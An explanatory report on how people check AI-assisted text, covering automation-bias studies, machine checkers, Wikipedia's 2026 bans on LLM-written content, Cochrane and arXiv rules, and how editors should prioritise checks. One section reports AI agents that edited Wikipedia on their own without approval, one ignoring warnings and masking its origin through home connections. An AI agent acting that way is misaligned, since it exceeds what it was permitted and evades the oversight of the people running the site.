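The experiments date from before most people had used an LLM, but a 2024 trial of diagnosis showed a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with an LLM and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

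Human review may not always improve AI output. In its developers' test, otto-SR missed far fewer relevant studies than the human screeners did. If the screeners had been free to overrule the program on every record, they might well have excluded trials that it had kept.

The average result applies mainly to tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in screening. When people created something, such as a text or an image, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but there were only 34 such results, so the difference could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

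Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the picture is too gloomy, because the people in these experiments seldom had a chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When people got AI explanations without that feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the combination did better by 0.30, though the plausible range for that figure includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong, and reviewers and Wikipedia editors seldom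 find out about the errors they let through.

### Three ways to divide the work

A person can correct an AI's draft, the AI can criticise a person's draft, or the two can work separately and somebody can settle their differences. Nobody seems to have tested all three on the same task, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies.

Correcting a draft takes the least effort. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result for this approach. It tested TrialMind, a program for systematic reviews built on LLMs from early 2024. In the user study, people extracted data from some papers by hand and corrected TrialMind's version for others. They were 23.5 per cent more accurate with TrialMind and took 63.4 per cent less time. They also screened studies by picking the ten most likely to be relevant out of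 100. When TrialMind had ranked the list first, they found 71.4 per cent more of the relevant studies in 44.2 per cent less time.

The study had only two participants, each of whom extracted data from ten papers, so one unusual paper or a participant's fatigue could have changed those percentages a lot. Wang and colleagues call it a pilot. The much larger Gartlehner trial also found that people who corrected an LLM's data saved time, but they were only about two percentage points more accurate. TrialMind sensibly lets users click on any value to see the passage it came from, which is close to the aid that worked best in Irons's experiment.

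Correcting an AI draft saves time only if the draft is good. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff, which found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could sometimes add to the editing work.

Having a person and an LLM extract the data separately takes longer than having the person check the LLM's work, but it exposes more errors. Suppose a review needs 1,000 figures from migraine trials, and the person and the LLM each get 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will get the same figure wrong in only about ten cases. The other 180 mistakes show up as disagreements, which somebody can settle by checking the paper. If the person instead only checks the LLM's list, catching 60 per cent of its errors would be a good result by the standards of these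 experiments. That would still leave 40 wrong figures unflagged.

Two people who both start from the LLM's figure are not working independently, so they may agree because each copied it. Beck and colleagues point out that studies that treat such agreement as a sign of quality may overestimate quality. Errors also tend to be more systematic when people start from a machine's suggestions. This matters in a review because random errors in ten trials may roughly cancel out, whereas ten errors in the same direction will shift the average.

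In the second half of Huang's experiment, specialists judged claims more accurately with help from an AI agent built on GPT-4.1. The agent checked the same claims after the specialists had given their own verdicts. Wherever it disagreed, it submitted its evidence, and the specialist decided who was right. The specialists alone had judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly, and the agent alone about 73 per cent, going by the published breakdown. After the specialists settled the disagreements, the figure was 80.4 per cent.

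The specialists judged these disputes fairly well. When they had been wrong and the agent was right, they accepted the correction 80 per cent of the time, though it misled them in 17 per cent of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. But both were wrong at the start on 11 per cent of the claims, and none of those judgments improved.

Two more rounds with stronger agents, the last of them built on GPT-5, brought the score to 90.9 per cent. The three rounds together took the experts about half as long as their original unaided check. No group of experts rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again.

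A formula can also combine independent answers, without a person making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes. According to Berger and colleagues, such gains are well documented. This method suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a study meets a review's criteria, but there is no obvious way to average two paragraphs about Drug X.

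For writing, it may be better to have the AI criticise a person's draft. Someone who has read the trials and drafted the paragraph already has an opinion, and the AI can only challenge it. But the writer may take a lack of criticism as approval. *Trusting the Tool* notes that automation bias includes missing problems that a system failed to flag, as well as following its bad advice.

Machine checks usually miss some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AI critic might therefore notice that someone had changed "a quarter" to "a half" in the Drug X article, but miss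 the deletion of a paragraph on side effects. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the pooled result could include many of them.

### Machine checkers and their blind spots

People stop using a checker that raises too many false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an LLM-based program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The program flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. That precision of 83.2 per cent is high enough to make the list worth an author's time. But when the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the program found only 60 per cent of them, and it did worse on text than on formulas. An author who fixed everything it flagged would still have many errors left.

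Wikipedia needs a slightly different kind of check, because most of its mistakes are mismatches between a sentence and the source it cites. *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2023) describes SIDE, a system that scores how well a cited page supports a claim, then searches the web for a better source. The researchers took the tenth of citations that SIDE scored lowest and showed people the old source beside SIDE's suggestion. People preferred the suggestion 70 per cent of the time. Wikipedia users who tried a demonstration version chose SIDE's first suggestion twice as often as the existing citation.

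These figures measure preference on the worst tenth, so an editor can't use them to work out how many bad citations SIDE left in the other nine tenths. SIDE also learned from existing Wikipedia citations, including any poor ones. Because it looks for a page that supports the sentence, it might well give the Drug X claim a better footnote without finding the two later trials that contradict it.

CLAIRE looks for contradictions instead. It takes a statement from Wikipedia, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that conflicts with it, and shows an editor both passages. Researchers used it to produce the estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of the English Wikipedia's facts contradict another. Semnani and colleagues report in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) that experienced editors found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies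 with CLAIRE in the same amount of time. Of these editors, 87.5 per cent also felt more confident, but the example of Biro's doctors shows that confidence proves little.

Using CLAIRE still requires an editor. On the researchers' test set, the best fully automatic system scored 75.1 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. This means that, given one statement that conflicts with the rest of Wikipedia and one that doesn't, it would rate the conflicting one as more suspicious about three times in four. Even a perfect version would only show that two passages disagree, and someone would still have to find out which is wrong.

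The verification program that Huang and colleagues built goes further than either, because it reads whole documents from across the web and gives a verdict with reasons. With GPT-5, it agreed with the final labels on 87.2 per cent of claims. Older programs that rely on search snippets agreed on 52 to 59 per cent with GPT-4.1. The comparison somewhat favours the new program, because the experts had revised some of those labels after reading its arguments. With GPT-4.1, the new program cost $1.16 a claim, or $116 for an article with 100 claims. That is small compared with the cost of a specialist's time, but a lot for a volunteer to pay.

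An LLM that checks another's writing may share its blind spots. Suppose a model writes that Drug X prevents migraine attacks but omits that the trial covered only people with frequent attacks. If it omitted this because it gives little weight to such limits, a second copy of the same model will probably approve the sentence. A model that catches 70 per cent of planted errors could therefore catch far fewer of its own, because it is least likely to write the errors it can easily recognise.

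Using a checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. In the knee surgery test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro usually failed on the same fields. But Litvak found that models' misses were only partly correlated, so combining models raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93.

Huang and colleagues also had AI agents settle each other's disagreements. The result was always better than that of the agent under review alone, even when both agents ran on GPT-4.1. The two used different search procedures, so they could find different documents. The reviewing agent's strength hardly mattered, which suggests that the result was limited by the evidence the two had found between them. A team that can afford only one model may therefore gain more from having the checker run its own search than from showing it the writer's sources and asking for a second opinion.

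### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes, which adds short corrections to posts on the social network X, has people judge the finished text. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The scoring formula treats each rating as the sum of several parts, including how generous the rater generally is, how well the note fits the rater's point of view, and how helpful the note is apart from those two factors. Only the last part counts in the note's favour. If a thousand people on one side love a note and everyone on the other side hates it, the formula attributes the enthusiasm to viewpoint and doesn't count it towards the note's score.

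In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI systems write notes, while people still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which sets out the idea, argues that this could produce notes faster without losing public trust, because a varied group of raters keeps the final say. This group resembles Wikipedia's politically mixed groups of editors, whose articles on politics had better ratings.

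But the raters need to be independent, and the method only corrects for disagreements that divide them, so a false claim that both sides find plausible can pass. Raters may also approve a well-written note without opening its source, and an AI system can write far more notes than volunteers have time to read. The paper also proposes training AI note writers on the raters' feedback. That should make the notes more useful, but it rewards whatever raters approve of, and Irons's participants approved of most things that came with a fluent explanation.

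### When a program can check every step

Mathematics is the one field where a machine can check an argument completely. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds. The program doesn't rely on plausibility, so it doesn't overlook the same errors as an LLM.

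In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long and spread over many publications, so probably few people have read all of it. AI agents wrote the formal version under the direction of Axiom's staff, and a program checked every step. This process revealed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but authors and referees had missed them despite understanding the subject far better than Beck's online workers understood emissions tables.

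People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. A proof about every group that meets certain conditions is worthless if no group can meet them as written. The checker would still accept the proof, because no group could be a counterexample. To rule out this error, a mathematician has to read the theorem and the definitions it rests on, which is far less work than reading the proof.

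Few claims in an encyclopedia or a systematic review can be derived from a set of rules. For the claim "Drug X reduces the risk of a migraine attack by a quarter", a program can confirm that 60 divided by 80 is 0.75, but it can't derive from any set of rules that the trial's diaries were accurate, or that the people who kept them are enough like the reader for the claim to be fair to that reader.

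## Who must approve AI-assisted text under current rules?

A person has to vouch for the Drug X sentence because no program can. Organisations that publish reference text have recently begun to specify who that person is and what they must do before approving text. Wikipedia's volunteers mostly tell editors to write the text themselves. The organisations behind systematic reviews let authors use AI for particular tasks and hold them responsible for the result. arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, now relies on journals and conferences to approve some articles.

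| | What the rule forbids | What a person must do | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia (March 2026) | Article text that an LLM wrote or rewrote | Review each suggested copyedit, check translations against the original | Whoever adds or restores the text |
| German Wikipedia (February 2026) | The same, and LLM text on discussion pages | Write their own text, check translations in full | The contributor |
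| Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and CEE (November 2025) | No kind of AI outright | Oversee the AI, justify it, and declare it if it makes or suggests judgments | The review's authors |
| arXiv, computer science (October 2025) | Review articles that haven't passed peer review | Get the article accepted by a journal or conference | The authors |

### How English Wikipedia reached its ban

Editors on the English Wikipedia normally discuss an article for seven days before an administrator deletes it. In August 2025 they agreed to skip the discussion for obvious machine text that nobody had checked. One sign, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, is a leftover phrase such as "Here is your article about", which a person checking the text would have removed.

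On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline against using LLMs to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This left a large gap, because somebody could still ask a chatbot for ten paragraphs on migraine drugs and add them to an existing article. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

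Ellia Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup proposed a replacement, and editors accepted it on 20 March 2026. By then a growing share of the reports reaching administrators concerned LLMs, and editors were "being overwhelmed", according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* in 404 Media. The article gives the vote as 40 to 2, which fits Adair's count of more than 40 participants. Roth's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* quotes the closing statement, which found "overwhelming support" for a rule that dealt with plainly harmful uses and allowed reasonable ones. The voters were a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors, though anyone could have joined the discussion.

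With two exceptions, the guideline bans using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that such text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies. Evidence from the audit of student articles had supported this concern two months earlier.

A Wikipedia editor may ask an LLM to copyedit their own writing and accept some of the changes after reviewing each one, as long as the LLM adds no content. The 22 March version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models let editors ask for "refinements". Within days, editors had narrowed this to "basic copyedits", the phrase in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which has less authority than a guideline, interprets the phrase strictly. Editors may use an LLM to correct spelling and punctuation, and occasionally to cut a redundant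 word or split a very long sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting.

The strictness makes sense for a sentence such as "Drug X may reduce the risk of a migraine attack in adults with frequent attacks." An LLM asked to tighten it could return "Drug X reduces the risk of migraine attacks." This is shorter and reads better, but it presents the effect as certain and extends it to everyone who gets migraines, neither of which the trial supports. An editor focused on style might accept it.

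The second exception is for translating articles from other Wikipedias. The editor has to know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. This excludes the people who most need a machine translation, because they can't read the original and so can't check the translation against it.

Editors can also use an LLM without putting its words in the article. They can use it to look for repetition in a long article or contradictions between the summary box and the text, suggest topics, propose an outline or criticise a paragraph. They then have to read the sources and decide whether the advice is sound. They may not paste an LLM's text into a draft page to improve later, because they would be starting from claims they did not choose.

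Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, told Adair that LLM text had long been frowned upon and that it was good to make this official. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the rule's intent but thought the rule was too weak.

### German Wikipedia and the Foundation

German Wikipedia's editors had already voted 208 to 108 for a ban in a poll that ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* contrasted the ban with the English Wikipedia's "softer approach". That description remained fair for about five weeks.

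The German rule is still wider, covering discussion pages as well as articles, and even some supporters thought that went too far. On the English Wikipedia, editors may hide comments that an LLM obviously wrote, and persistent offenders risk a block, but someone with weak English may use an LLM to check their grammar. German Wikipedia also bans tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one. Its editors may accept an LLM's spelling and grammar corrections but may not copy its other suggestions, and they may use AI for research if they assess the results themselves. It also bans AI-generated pictures, except for purposes such as illustrating an article about image generators.

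Several opponents argued that such a big change should need a two-thirds majority. The ban got 65.8 per cent, so it would have met that standard if three voters had switched sides. Others thought the rule unenforceable without a reliable way to detect AI text. The policy partly reflects this difficulty, since administrators may block someone only on very clear evidence and must leave doubtful cases alone.

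According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), administrators can immediately delete an article if it is recognisably unreviewed AI text, or if its evidence is implausible, invented or attributed to the wrong source. More than 100 volunteers are joining a project modelled on WikiProject AI Cleanup to check sources and details such as ISBNs. This checking is slow, but it produces evidence about the article itself.

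In May 2026, Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a rule similar to English Wikipedia's. The person who adds or edits material there has final responsibility for it, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

The Wikimedia Foundation leaves such rules to each encyclopedia's volunteers. Its own AI strategy, published in April 2025 under the motto "Humans First", covers the tools it provides. The Foundation wants AI to help volunteers research, find errors and fight vandalism, without replacing them, and it prefers models whose workings outsiders can inspect. Either ban would allow nearly all of this.

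In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing "Simple Article Summaries", short AI-generated versions of articles for readers. Editors called it a "ghastly idea" and objected that readers would lose trust in the site, and the Foundation halted the project the same month. Editors can rewrite a bad sentence in an article, but the Foundation had proposed adding text that no volunteer had written. The Foundation said it was still interested in generative AI. A year later Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia didn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly, Kitson reports.

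### Deleting text without finding the mistake

Under the English Wikipedia's ban, an editor who can be nearly certain that an LLM wrote a passage may remove it without identifying a false statement. Whoever adds the passage or wants it back has to show that it complies with policy. By contrast, an editor who wants to remove an ordinary bad paragraph has to explain what is wrong with it, which may mean reading every source it cites.

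Wikipedia's AI Cleanup policies page limits speedy deletion, the fastest and narrowest method, to pages that could only plausibly have come from an LLM and that nobody seems to have reasonably reviewed. These conditions seldom apply, because a person can easily delete telltale phrases such as "Here is your article about". Editors more often use the ordinary deletion process or move the page out of the encyclopedia to be rewritten as a draft.

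In 2026 Wikipedia added a procedure for people who have posted a lot of AI text. Suppose an editor has written 60 articles about medicines, and a public discussion concludes that the editor very probably used a chatbot for many of them. Under the guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, others can then undo that person's additions to existing pages without reviewing each one, if the timing and pattern match the edits already judged to be AI text. If the person was the only significant author of an article, any editor can propose deleting it. After five days, an administrator who hasn't been involved checks the case and deletes the article if nobody has objected.

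Anyone can save the text by taking responsibility for it, which means checking the sources, deciding whether the content belongs in the article and rewriting where necessary. The edit summary must include an invitation to do so. Some accurate articles will still be lost, because a volunteer has to notice them within five days or ask for the deleted page to be restored. The editors seem to prefer losing a few sound articles to reading 60 suspicious ones.

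Software now catches some text before it reaches this stage. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia's editing page has warned people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning presumably helps newcomers who don't know the rule but does little to deter people who already know it.

### Why a detector score isn't enough

These powers make it important to know whether an LLM wrote the text, but detectors flag some human writing and miss some LLM writing. The guideline therefore requires more evidence than stylistic signs before anyone restricts an editor, and recommends checking the editor's recent edits and whether the text follows the content policies.

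According to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide, people who use LLMs heavily can tell whether an article is AI-generated about 90 per cent of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely.

That is too optimistic unless about half the articles the expert reads are AI-generated. Suppose the expert reads 100 new articles, 20 of them written by chatbots, and judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. The expert flags 18 chatbot articles and eight human ones, so 31 per cent of the flags are wrong. The guide rates the best detection programs as more than 95 per cent accurate. At exactly 95 per cent, a program would flag 19 chatbot articles and four human ones, and 17 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Editors probably do somewhat better, because they look first at articles that already seem suspicious.

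The page history provides better evidence than the wording. If somebody added the passage before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it. The guide tells editors to find the original edit for every suspected text, and this check dispels many suspicions.

Editors can be falsely accused. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused over an article that was mostly their own work. The English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee dismissed a formal complaint about it, and the Wikimedia Foundation's trust and safety team rejected another. This is one side of an unresolved dispute. Whoever is right, the editor was in a bad position because it is hard to prove that you wrote something yourself.

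### An agent takes responsibility

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the account's article on Long Bets, a website for long-range wagers, a competent summary that would have passed a casual review. Patrollers recognised the style and raised the matter on 6 March.

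The account replied that it was an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions on its own. It ran on Anthropic's Claude model and the open-source software OpenClaw. Its user page soon included the statement "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

A human editor who wrote that would be making a promise others could hold them to. They might be embarrassed by a mistake, lose friends on the site or spend an evening fixing it. None of this applies to an agent, and its operator can start another under a new name. The promise also doesn't provide the independent check that Wikipedia's rules require. According to the agent's blog, which Gizmodo quotes, its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles and made the changes without human approval.

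An administrator had clear grounds to block the agent's account. The November 2025 guideline already prohibited new articles written by LLMs, and Wikipedia has long required bots to be approved before they run. Even the agent called the block fair on its blog. When the blocking editor returned to ask what the account was for, the agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. It then posted a complaint about the conduct of another editor who had challenged it, and lost the ability to edit its own talk page.

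Nobody knew whether the agent had named its real operator. If it had, the operator's own software had revealed their identity, which Wikipedia strictly forbids doing to an editor. Otherwise, holding the named person accountable would have meant punishing a stranger. Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent, but the block would have been correct in that case too.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and made LLM-generated edits to a range of articles through home internet connections, which hid its origin. Administrators blocked it as well. Wikipedia's older rules on bots were mainly about speed, and an agent that edits at a human pace can easily comply with them. Lebleu, however, worried about constant editing and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The ban passed the day after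 the second report.

### Permission by task in systematic reviews

Cochrane authors publish their reviews under their own names, register a plan before they start and go through peer review, so there is always somebody to ask about a mistake. This is probably why the organisations behind systematic reviews chose to regulate the use of AI rather than forbid it.

Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE) set out their position in a November 2025 joint statement by Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues. Under it, authors may use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the methods or integrity of the review, and a person must oversee it. Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments.

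A team that wants an LLM to screen abstracts for a review of Drug X therefore has to argue that the LLM is good enough for this search and these criteria, and its popularity isn't sufficient evidence. The team could, for instance, report how the LLM did on records that people had already screened.

RAISE, the wider set of recommendations whose aims the joint statement supports, also gives duties to others, including tool developers and review publishers. This is sensible because review authors can't find out on their own what a company tested or when it changed the model.

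Under Cochrane's guidance on searching, whether AI is permitted depends on the task. An AI search agent can be acceptable when a team is taking a first look to decide whether a review of Drug X is worth doing, but not once the formal search has begun.

Such permissions need better evidence than most developers provide, and Cochrane's platform study of Laser AI and Nested Knowledge is meant to supply it. Its researchers can drop a failing tool or add a new one during the study, and permission could likewise lapse when a new version of a tool does worse. The joint statement assumes that oversight improves the result, and the study's comparison of each tool with and without human help should show by how much.

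### What a disclosure tells the reader

A disclosure tells readers where AI took part, but they mostly have to trust the author about the checking. The meta-analysis of maternal RSV vaccination, for example, names the model, lists its tasks and reports that the author made the final decisions. That is more informative than "we used AI tools", but "made the final decisions" could describe someone who reread every paper or someone who skimmed the model's recommendations and agreed. The doctors who missed two thirds of the planted errors in AI-drafted replies also made the final decisions.

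An author could remove the doubt by reporting how many of the model's decisions a person compared with the full paper and how many that person changed. If the person changed none of 900 decisions, for example, either the model was extremely accurate or nobody really checked its work.

The Wikipedian's article about TomWikiAssist ends by disclosing that the writer used Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse long talk pages, organise notes and act as "an often-ignored copy-editor". Readers can't verify this disclosure either, but "often-ignored" at least describes how the writer treated the suggestions. The English Wikipedia would probably allow all three uses, provided that the copyediting was basic.

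### arXiv lets somebody else decide

arXiv's moderators check whether a paper belongs on the site, and they don't review its findings. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Review by a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, generally doesn't count. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and its announcement described most of them as little more than annotated bibliographies. An LLM can produce one of those in minutes.

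The rule applies to every submission, so nobody has to determine whether an LLM wrote it. This avoids false accusations and arguments about detectors. However, a researcher who writes an excellent survey by hand must wait months for a journal's decision before posting it on arXiv, and a poor AI-written survey can still appear if it gets past the referees. Authors remain responsible for everything in a paper they sign, however they produced it.

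In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in any subject, as a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October. A cap on individuals restrains the most prolific submitters, but it has no effect on many people each submitting one more paper than they used to.

### Should the rule depend on the text or the task?

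The best argument for a ban is that AI text can take volunteers much longer to check than it takes a newcomer to add. A newcomer can paste in an article on Drug X in a minute, and if nearly every cited sentence fails verification, a volunteer may need several hours to clean it up. Allowing AI text "after human review" would not solve this, because everyone would claim to have reviewed it and volunteers would have to read the sources to find out who had. Under a ban, they can instead check whether a chatbot wrote the text, which is easier. Some editors also value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that he hoped readers would come to see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people, and Lebleu has described the aim as preserving Wikipedia's human-written core, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

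Critics reply that volunteers can tell whether AI wrote a text only when the person who submitted it is careless or honest. In Wikipedia's typical example of a certain case, given on its information page, an editor who has created many articles admits, when asked, that they are AI-generated. TomWikiAssist also confessed. Once people learn that they can lose all their articles by admitting this, fewer will do so, and the encyclopedia will lose its best source of information about which text needs checking. The ban also rules out systems such as WikiCrow, whose statements about genes matched their sources more often than those written by volunteers.

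This reply is right about the incentive to hide chatbot use but less persuasive about the lost articles, because most people pasting in chatbot text are not using anything like WikiCrow. An editor who secretly uses a chatbot but checks every claim against its source breaks the rule and does little harm. The editors who get caught are disproportionately those who didn't check, and their text is what Wikipedia most needs to remove.

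Supporters of permission by task point out that people make mistakes too. If a person checking data extracted by Claude is faster than people working alone and at least as accurate, as in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, a ban would slow reviews without making them more accurate, and patients would wait longer for an up-to-date review of Drug X. Supporters also argue that copying a publication year is much less risky than judging selective reporting, so a single rule would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

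The main objection to permission by task is that the people who decide whether a tool is good enough are the ones whose time it saves. In that trial, adjudicators compared the results, but an ordinary review team has nobody to do this. Its members may sincerely report that a person checked everything, even if that person caught only half the errors. A peer reviewer who sees only the finished table is unlikely to notice the rest. Permission by task therefore works best where review teams publish their extracted data and screening decisions, so that an outsider can check a few.

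Small Wikipedias are the hardest case for both sides. An encyclopedia with a handful of volunteers may never cover most subjects without AI. Pavanaja, an editor of the Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, calls AI-assisted writing a "game changer" but admits that checking the facts takes a lot of time. Since April 2025, editors of the Korean Wikipedia have had WikiVault, a popular tool that helps them translate and write articles with AI. Its inventor, Ykhwong, sees it as an assistant for beginners, not a replacement for editors.

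But both languages have plenty of speakers who can read the result. The Greenlandic Wikipedia had very few, and even its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, wasn't a native speaker. Wikimedia Deutschland says faulty AI-supported translations increasingly flooded the site until Wehr asked the wider community whether it should continue. The Greenlandic Wikipedia has since closed.

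## What should people check when they cannot check everything?

Rules that require a person to review AI text depend on that person having enough time. An editor who spends five minutes on each claim can check about 100 in a working day. If the draft contains 400, the editor has to choose which ones to check.

### What one check is worth

The value of a check depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, how likely the checker is to catch it, and how long the check takes:

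value per minute = chance of an error × harm × chance of catching it ÷ minutes

The editor can measure harm in any unit, as long as it is the same one throughout. Suppose an AI-drafted review of migraine drugs has 300 descriptive claims, such as where a trial took place, and 100 numerical claims, such as how much a drug cut the risk.

| | Descriptive | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 | 100 |
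| Share that are wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Number of errors | 12 | 12 |
| Harm from each error | 1 | 5 |
| Expected harm | 12 | 60 |
| Harm removed by one check | 0.032 | 0.48 |

The total expected harm is 72 units. The editor has time for 100 checks, and each check has an 80 per cent chance of catching an error that is present. Checking claims at random would reach about a quarter of the errors and catch 80 per cent of those, removing 14.4 units of harm. Checking only the numerical claims would remove 48.

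A numerical check removes 15 times as much expected harm as a descriptive one, so it would be the better choice even if it took ten times as long. Other checks take almost no effort. A program can test whether every cited source exists before the editor opens any of them, which is worth doing even if few turn out to be invented.

A catch rate of 80 per cent is a high estimate, since people caught a smaller share of the errors in most of the experiments with planted mistakes. If the rate were lower by the same proportion for both kinds of claim, checking would remove less harm, but the ranking of the two kinds would stay the same. The ranking could change if the editor is good at spotting wrong digits but bad at spotting missing qualifiers, as many people in those experiments were.

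### Why some checks should be random

An editor who checks the 100 numerical claims will find about ten errors and learn nothing about the other 300 claims. Reporting that 10 per cent of the review was mistaken would overstate the true error rate, which is 6 per cent. The editor's guess about the descriptive claims could also be very wrong. If 40 per cent of them were mistaken, they would cause 120 units of harm, twice as much as the numerical claims, and checking only the numerical claims would never reveal this.

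Checking a random sample of claims can help estimate the error rate of a whole work. Suppose an editor checks 100 claims drawn at random from a large reference work and finds no errors. If 3 per cent of all its claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. The editor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3 per cent. This assumes that the editor catches every error in the sample. If the editor catches only 80 per cent of errors, the limit rises to 3.7 per cent, or up to 3,700 errors in a work with 100,000 claims.

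If the editor of the migraine review uses 20 of the 100 checks on random descriptive claims, the expected harm removed falls from 48 to 39. Finding no errors in those 20 would rule out only error rates above about 17 per cent, but the checks would almost certainly expose an error rate of 40 per cent. If the team keeps using the same model for similar reviews, it can combine the samples to get a tighter limit on the error rate.

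The editor can also sample at random within each kind of claim and weight the results. Suppose a quarter of the claims in a review are numerical and the rest are descriptive. The editor checks 50 of each and finds six errors in the numerical claims and two in the descriptive ones. Combining the samples gives an error rate of 8 per cent, which is too high because numerical claims make up half the sample. Weighting the error rate for each kind by its share of the review gives the correct estimate of 6 per cent.

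Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, spread their audit across groups in a similar way. They had three LLMs extract data from 58 trials and used Gemini to grade the answers. Two people then graded 900 of the answers without seeing Gemini's grades, and they agreed with Gemini on 96 per cent. The sample included up to 30 answers from each combination of model, method and type of data. That is too few to judge any one combination reliably, but spreading the sample kept easy data from dominating it.

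An audit also needs an estimate of how many errors the checkers miss. A team can get one by planting a few errors and counting how many the checkers catch, as long as someone removes the rest before publication.

### When a second check is worth having

Two checkers who each miss 20 per cent of errors together miss 4 per cent if their misses are unrelated. If the second checker misses 60 per cent of the errors the first one missed, they together miss 12 per cent. A team that wrongly assumed the misses were unrelated would then publish three times as many errors as it expected.

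Suppose the editor of the migraine review has checked all the numerical claims, which still carry 12 units of expected harm, and a colleague can do another 100 checks. Rechecking the numerical claims would remove 9.6 units if the colleague's check is independent of the editor's, but 4.8 if the colleague tends to miss the same errors. Checking 100 descriptive claims for the first time would remove only 3.2. Rechecking the numerical claims is better in both cases, but an independent check removes twice as much expected harm, which is a good reason to hide the editor's verdicts from the colleague, as in independent double review.

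### When can reviewers stop screening?

A reviewer who stops a search early also leaves some items unchecked. Many screening programs rank records by how relevant they seem and update the ranking as the reviewer makes decisions. Most of the relevant studies then appear early, but the reviewer saves time only by stopping before the end of the list.

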